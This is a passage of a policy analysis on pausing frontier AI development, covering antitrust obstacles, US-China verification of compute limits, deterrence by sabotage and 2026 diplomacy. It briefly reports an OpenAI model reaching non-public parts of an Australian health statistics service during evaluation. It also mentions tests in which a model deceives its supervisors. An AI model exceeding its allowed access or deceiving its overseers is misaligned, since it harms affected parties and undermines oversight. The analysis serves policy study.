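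Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The precedent is mixed, because having examiners inside the largest American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Those examiners also had legal authority to be there, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators in and could ask them to leave, unless legislation gave them a right to stay.

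Evaluators may also be unable to share what they find. METR has studied how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, but the public has only a redacted version of its report. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, as strongly suspecting that the full version contains loss figures like those OpenAI published, though Calvin stresses that he has no inside information. Anthropic has since published such figures, but for some weeks outsiders could not check all the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

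Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a company's training would help its rivals catch up. But rivals don't need a full account to slow down together. An evaluator could tell them only that a company had kept to the limit, had broken it, or had not provided enough access to tell. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, so it would help if the same organisation worked at all the companies, as in the third version of the 2023 scheme. However, that organisation would then hold every frontier developer's secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

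### Competition law

A lawyer might see an agreement to slow down as a cartel. The Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements between American companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle that any coordinated pausing scheme must overcome.

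A safety motive may not legally protect an agreement between rival companies to slow down. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that said competition was making their products dangerous would be making much the same argument.

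European law is no more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three companies had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Unlike their agreement, which harmed the public, a slowdown in AI might protect it. But the case shows that rivals can break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even without fixing prices.

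The surest way round the problem is for a legislature to impose the limit, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The President can also approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government did this in 2020 to let companies cooperate on medical supplies, but to approve a slowdown it would have to find that the agreement served national defence. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by saying that officials had known about it and approved. The President's signature on the White House Accord would probably not protect the companies either.

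Companies could also adopt the limits separately, as in Kaplan's account of the OpenAI proposal. A company is generally free to slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow. The legal risk rises if the companies first meet to set the limits, and falls if an independent body sets them and each company decides alone whether to accept them. Alaga and Schuett similarly suggest that passing warnings through a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns.

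The limits that are easiest to check probably carry the most legal risk. A shared cap on compute or loss closely resembles an output quota. A shared safety standard, which each company may meet as fast as it can, looks more like ordinary industry standard-setting, which courts treat more leniently. But such a standard leaves the most to judgement. Companies that want a clear numerical limit therefore need a government to impose or approve it. Whatever its motives, OpenAI was right in June to say that companies cannot settle the matter alone.

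### Companies and models outside the deal

An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not bind companies that refused to join. Meta continued at full speed while OpenAI paused in August, and in Gan's model one company's restraint does little unless the others match it. A law would address this problem inside the United States, because it would also apply to companies that had not volunteered.

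An agreement among American companies would not apply to Chinese developers. If the 60- to 90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, the American companies would stay ahead if China is nine months behind, but not if it is two weeks behind. Estimates of China's lag cover that whole range. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models and methods. The agreement could also let the limit lapse or loosen if an outsider comes close to reaching it.

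Open-weight models make the exit easier to operate because anyone can download and measure them, so participants would soon know if one had reached their limit. But they also make the limit harder to maintain. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by about four months this year. If the leaders stopped advancing for longer than that, open-weight models might catch up, with no evaluators and no waiting period. The leaders could slow this down by delaying their own releases, as in Hall's narrower agreement, because a developer can't distil a model it can't access.

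A joint slowdown among American companies is therefore most useful for a few months. During that time, it removes each company's fear of its nearest rival, which by Gan's calculation accounts for most of its reluctance to wait.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

According to The Executive Brief, critics called Anthropic's June proposal cover for the company's stock market listing. Amodei admits that his calls for regulation have brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Such motives are hard to prove or disprove, so examining who would benefit from each limit is more useful.

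Expensive safety cases favour large companies, which can afford the staff to write them. A cap on compute helps the leaders if everyone must devote the same share to research, because the biggest company then still does the most. It helps the followers if everyone gets the same absolute amount. A limit on loss or capability also favours followers, since the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. On Anthropic's index its best internal model scores 186.3, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the measure that Kaplan prefers could well stop Anthropic first. (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies' models ran in different test configurations, and OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model too.)

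Amodei's outline for legislation also omits some provisions that a company seeking regulatory capture would want. According to Mowshowitz, it would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Since June, Anthropic has also asked for large developers' legal duties to start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. That change would cover more of Anthropic's own models, but also smaller competitors that are now exempt.

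Karpf would object even if every motive were pure, because he does not think the industry should regulate itself. Larsen and colleagues observe that in OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki names nobody to rule on whether a company has kept within the limits, and their support depends on there being a reasonable third party. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period. An agency could also make the other decisions, including what counts as a significant improvement and when a limit should rise, but it would need staff who understand frontier training and do not hope to work for one of the companies.

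## Could a pause lead to an agreement between rival states?

The United States can hold back AGI development for more than a few months without losing its lead only if China slows down too, so a long halt would need an agreement between the two governments. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how a government-run AGI project could try to reach one. In her scenario, the project has stopped frontier training because of an imminent catastrophic danger. The board finds the danger credible, and it doesn't look possible to continue safely for some time. The United States would then:

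1. tell China that it has paused;
2. ideally, give China evidence of the dangerous capabilities that it can check for itself;
3. start work towards a non-proliferation treaty.

Officials would write this plan in advance, in about as much detail as the US nuclear war plan of 1961 to 2003. They would also write plans for a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power.

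Hastings-Woodhouse would also keep the analysts who track China's progress strictly separate from the teams building AGI. Builders who wanted to go faster, or to restart during a pause, would have a motive to exaggerate how close China was. The analysts, perhaps based in an office of the Defense Department, would watch how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in, and what the most important researchers and companies are doing.

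### Convincing a rival that the halt is real

An announcement that training has stopped proves little by itself, because a government still training in secret would have reason to make the same announcement. The Soviet Union met this problem in August 1985, when it stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. American officials called the offer propaganda and said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of an American pause that began shortly after a large training run ended.

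Suppose China initially sees a 30% chance that the United States has really stopped. A government that had stopped would certainly announce it, and one that was cheating would make the same announcement 80% of the time, so the announcement should raise China's estimate only to 35%. If Chinese inspectors then visit the main data centres, and a cheating government would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should raise the estimate to 84%. In the version of the assurance game where pausing together is worth 3, each side should pause if it sees more than a 50% chance that the other will. In this example, only the inspection would change China's best choice.

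The inspectors would have to keep coming back, because a programme can restart within hours.

### Proving the danger without passing it on

Sharing evidence of a dangerous capability can help a rival acquire that capability. If American officials showed that a model could design a new pathogen, China would learn that this was possible and perhaps how to do it. It would also learn how far ahead the American programme was, which could persuade it to speed up.

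Evidence that developers cannot control a model is safer to share than evidence of what the model can do. American researchers could describe a test in which their model deceives its supervisors, and Chinese researchers could run the same test on their own models. If those models also failed, China would have evidence from a source it trusted, and it would have learned nothing about how to build a stronger model. But the test might not work on weaker models, because some dangers appear only as capability grows.

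China might then want to run its own tests on the American model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify three difficulties: confirming that the right model is being tested, keeping both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. For the first two, they suggest running the test in a secure part of the chip that accepts only code both governments have approved, so that neither side could copy the model or see the other's confidential data. But current chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and the science of testing is still young. China could also suspect that the Americans had trained the model to misbehave for the test, so it would need some record of how they made it.

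### Negotiating before the lead runs out

A pause has sometimes led quickly to a treaty. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them all. They left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

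Negotiations usually take longer than a leading programme can pause. Iran and six other countries needed 20 months to get from an interim nuclear deal in November 2013 to a final one in July 2015. In the earlier example, a programme with a nine-month lead could stop for only about seven months. A rival could also drag out the talks on purpose, since it would gain on the leader every month the pause lasted.

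The talks with Iran lasted as long as they did partly because the interim deal froze the most worrying nuclear work and let inspectors in. The United States could similarly ask China for a short freeze on both sides, with simple inspections, while diplomats negotiated the rest. It could make its own pause depend on China's, as Kennedy did with atmospheric nuclear tests. If China raced ahead, the United States would resume work, so China would lose the benefit of the American pause and the American programme would risk only the weeks it took to find out.

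### What inspectors can see in a data centre

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far its operators have enriched the uranium, which shows whether the fuel is for power or for weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre offers no such physical evidence, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out what the chips were computing. The table gives the main methods that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

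| Method | What it can show | What it needs | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Access to the buildings; could begin at once | Keep some chips undeclared |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | New chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering | Extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
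| Records of what chips did, with some jobs run again | That declared jobs were genuine | A data centre that both sides trust | Use hours that nobody has checked |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but can't efficiently train a large model together | Small changes to existing equipment, and regular access | Use training methods that need less communication |
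| A secure processor attached to each chip | That the chip's work matches its declaration | Under two years to design and test one version, which could then go onto existing chips | Defeat the protection against tampering |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Access to staff | Intimidate them |

A chip can prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal is faster. If a signal from a server in Beijing travels to the chip and back within four thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Signals from more servers would narrow down its location.

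Checking what the chips are used for is harder. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and inspectors can account for all but 500,000 chip-hours, the operator could have done at most 7.2 × 10^23 operations in secret. That is within a limit of 10^24 operations for a single run, but the operator could exceed the limit by hiding as much again the next month. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 operations in a single month, inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the chip-hours at this site, and more than 99.5% at a site with 200,000 chips.

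They would need to repeat only a random sample of the work. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, rerunning 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false job. But both governments would first have to trust the machines that reran the jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

A secure processor could also block forbidden work, for example by preventing connections to chips outside an approved group. This is the domestic chip control described earlier, but harder to arrange because both states have to trust it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. China would probably accept such devices only if its own engineers could examine the design and American chips carried them too.

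Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, provided they have enough political will. Most methods that protect secrets need years of research, but states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Two governments in a crisis could therefore begin with inspectors, cameras and locked doors, but they would have to let foreign officials into some of their most sensitive buildings. Better tools would reduce the need for this access.

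### Why the tools have to come before the crisis

Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that developers could build convincing prototypes of flexible secure processors in about 18 months of concerted work. If a programme can pause for only seven months, that work has to start at least 11 months before the pause for the prototypes to be ready by its end. Factories would then need more time to produce the devices.

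Scher and Thiergart also want early work on tracking existing chips, building data centres that both sides trust, protecting weights against theft, and designing chips that can run models but not train them. Stolen weights make verification harder because a state can't monitor a model's use if it doesn't know who has copies.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes starting a verification project in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, possibly Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The project would be separate from the core AGI effort, since verification tools reveal much less than a frontier model does. Its staff would need less stringent security clearances and could work with foreign researchers. The government could also give Nvidia a defence contract to help develop the hardware.

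Her precedent for cooperation between rivals is the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty had still not come into force because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American officials wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and time the shock wave as it crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred to measure the tremors from a distance.

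The two governments jointly tried both methods. In August 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. By 1990 they had agreed on rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

The United States and China could run a similar experiment before they agreed to limit anything. Each would let the other's inspectors into one data centre, where the operators would train a model on some days and run it without training on others. The inspectors would try to identify the training days without learning anything confidential. The operators could use an old open-weight model, so neither side would risk much.

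The precedent is encouraging about the technical work but less so about speed. The treaty took 16 years to come into force, and the experiment happened only after relations had improved and both leaders wanted agreements. Verification helped them conclude a deal, but it was probably not why they wanted one.

### A slowdown until 2040 and a draft treaty

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Its preferred deal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree under the plan to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

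This openness would make secret projects harder to hide, but it would also teach training methods to anyone outside the deal. The plan therefore depends on controlling chips well enough that outsiders can't make much use of what they read. Its authors recognise that Congress is gridlocked and relations with China are tense. They recommend it anyway because they think it is right, even if politicians are unlikely to listen.

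Lifland suggests another possible aim for the talks, a draft treaty he calls Plan S. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

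The limit is very strict. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation, and even DeepSeek's efficiently trained V3 took more than three times as much. This leaves a safety margin in case training methods improve. A ban is also easier to check than a gradual slowdown, in which inspectors must decide whether each step is small enough. But the ban would stop frontier training everywhere, including in countries that saw no danger. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

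### Coordination while export controls stay

Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate among themselves, and also with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible". He would keep export controls on chips throughout. In a footnote to his November essay, he applauds the new incident hotline with China.

Scher and Thiergart offer some support for this approach. They point out that if export controls and security were strong enough to preserve the American lead, the US government could, at least for a while, control frontier development through domestic law without China's agreement. Export controls also concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in inspections.

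China would see an offer to slow down together as one-sided if it came with chip export controls meant to keep China behind. China's government has already dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script. That reaction does not show how it would respond to a deal that relaxed the controls in return for inspections. The controls might be the most valuable thing the United States has to trade. If Chinese data centres accepted cameras and connection limits, the United States could let them buy more chips with less risk of a secret training run. Amodei would object that an authoritarian state could expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

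Amodei would protect the American lead, while Lifland would give up some of it to get talks started. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right that the lead makes China willing to talk, a long pause before the talks would weaken the American position, but a short one with a stated end would mostly preserve it.

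### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also hold back because it expects its rivals to wreck its project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others would respond first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this deterrence already exists and that states should make it more stable by communicating more clearly.

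Deterrence is attractive partly because it needs no treaty and little trust. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to be prepared for threats of attack, including nuclear strikes, from a nuclear-armed adversary that believes an American project is about to gain a decisive advantage. A pause that China could verify would remove much of the reason for such an attack.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that deterrence would work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to retaliate. To stop an AI project, a state would have to strike first, in peacetime, before the project had harmed it. The state might also be unsure whether the project was close to success, and the project could survive the strike if its staff had copies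 of the model elsewhere.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clearer red lines and would have to act on them earlier. If AI models were already improving themselves quickly, a rival might have only weeks to notice, decide and act.

The threat could also make verification harder. A government that feared sabotage would want to hide and disperse its data centres, while inspectors need to know where they are. An attacker could also use the inspectors' site lists to choose targets. States that wanted both inspections and deterrence would need an early agreement not to attack declared facilities, much as India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites they promise not to attack.

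### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments are now talking about AI incidents, but not about slowing AI development. They held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably use the talks in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but say little.

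On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out made agreement easier, but talks about a limit on training would have to include chips, because inspectors would check compliance by counting them.

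The presidents accepted the idea later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

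The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American attack. But nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan has said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

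If a programme paused, officials could at least use the channel to tell China what had happened. They could test it before any pause with small, true reports, so that China had some reason to believe a larger one.

In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange practices for testing models before release and warned that their interests "will not always coincide". He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In June, he had said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

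Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Public reports do not make clear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place.

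### What Chinese officials and scientists say

Chinese officials speak more warmly of cooperation than American officials. They have called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesman described the September talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

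None of this commits China to a limit on training. A country that is behind gives up little by calling for cooperation, and a call for human control could mean anything from a ban on automated research to a rule that a person signs off on decisions. American negotiators could find out how serious Xi is by asking for something specific, such as a joint experiment on inspections.

Some of China's most respected researchers share the fear that might lead an American programme to pause. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in Beijing. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their statement does not bind China's government, but researchers like Yao could help to judge American evidence, and Chinese leaders would be more likely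 to believe them than a foreign government.

### If the rival refuses

A paused programme whose offer China rejects has to decide whether to start again. Use the same values as before: a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a catastrophe −C. Let x be the chance that the programme's own system would cause a catastrophe, and y the chance that the rival's would. If only the first system to be finished matters, the programme does better by resuming when

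1 − x > (x − y)C

The programme's chance of winning cancels out, so a programme that is sure to finish first should make the same choice as one that probably won't. The choice depends on whether its own system is more dangerous than its rival's. If its own system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe (x) and the rival's has a 20% chance (y), the programme should resume only if a catastrophe would be less than seven times as bad as a safe win would be good (C < 7). Someone who thought it would be ten times as bad should stay paused, even though the rival carries on. If safety work during the pause lowered x to 20%, resuming would be better whatever the value of C.

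The calculation is too simple because it overlooks the possibility that both systems would be built in any case. Resuming would then add a danger instead of replacing one, which strengthens the case for staying paused. Leaders will also be tempted to assume that their own system is the safer one. A programme that stopped because its model was dangerous should require new evidence before claiming that the model is now less dangerous than its rival's.

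While paused, the programme can lower x through safety research and lower y by giving the rival safety methods that do little to improve capability. It must also protect the weights of the model that prompted the pause, since a rival that stole them would have the dangerous system without any of the safety work.

The right response also depends on why China refused. If its leaders don't believe the United States has stopped, the United States could invite inspectors in before asking for anything in return. If they don't believe in the danger, their own scientists need better evidence of it. If they think they can win the race, more talking won't help much, and the United States would have to make winning harder or less attractive, for example by tightening export controls or promising to share the benefits of a safe system.

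If China is determined to race whatever happens, Lifland falls back on Plan B, which combines a slow restart with attempts to gain more time by slowing China down. The plan needs a good estimate of China's progress, because going as slowly as possible leaves little room for error. Attempts to slow China down could also provoke retaliation, though open measures such as export controls are less likely to do so than secret sabotage.

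If China refused a halt, the United States could keep a smaller offer open. China might still agree to report incidents, keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or take part in a trial of inspections. The Soviet Union ended its moratorium on nuclear testing in February 1987 without persuading the United States to join. During the moratorium, however, it had let a private group of American scientists set up instruments near its main test site, and 18 months after it resumed testing, the two governments were measuring each other's explosions.
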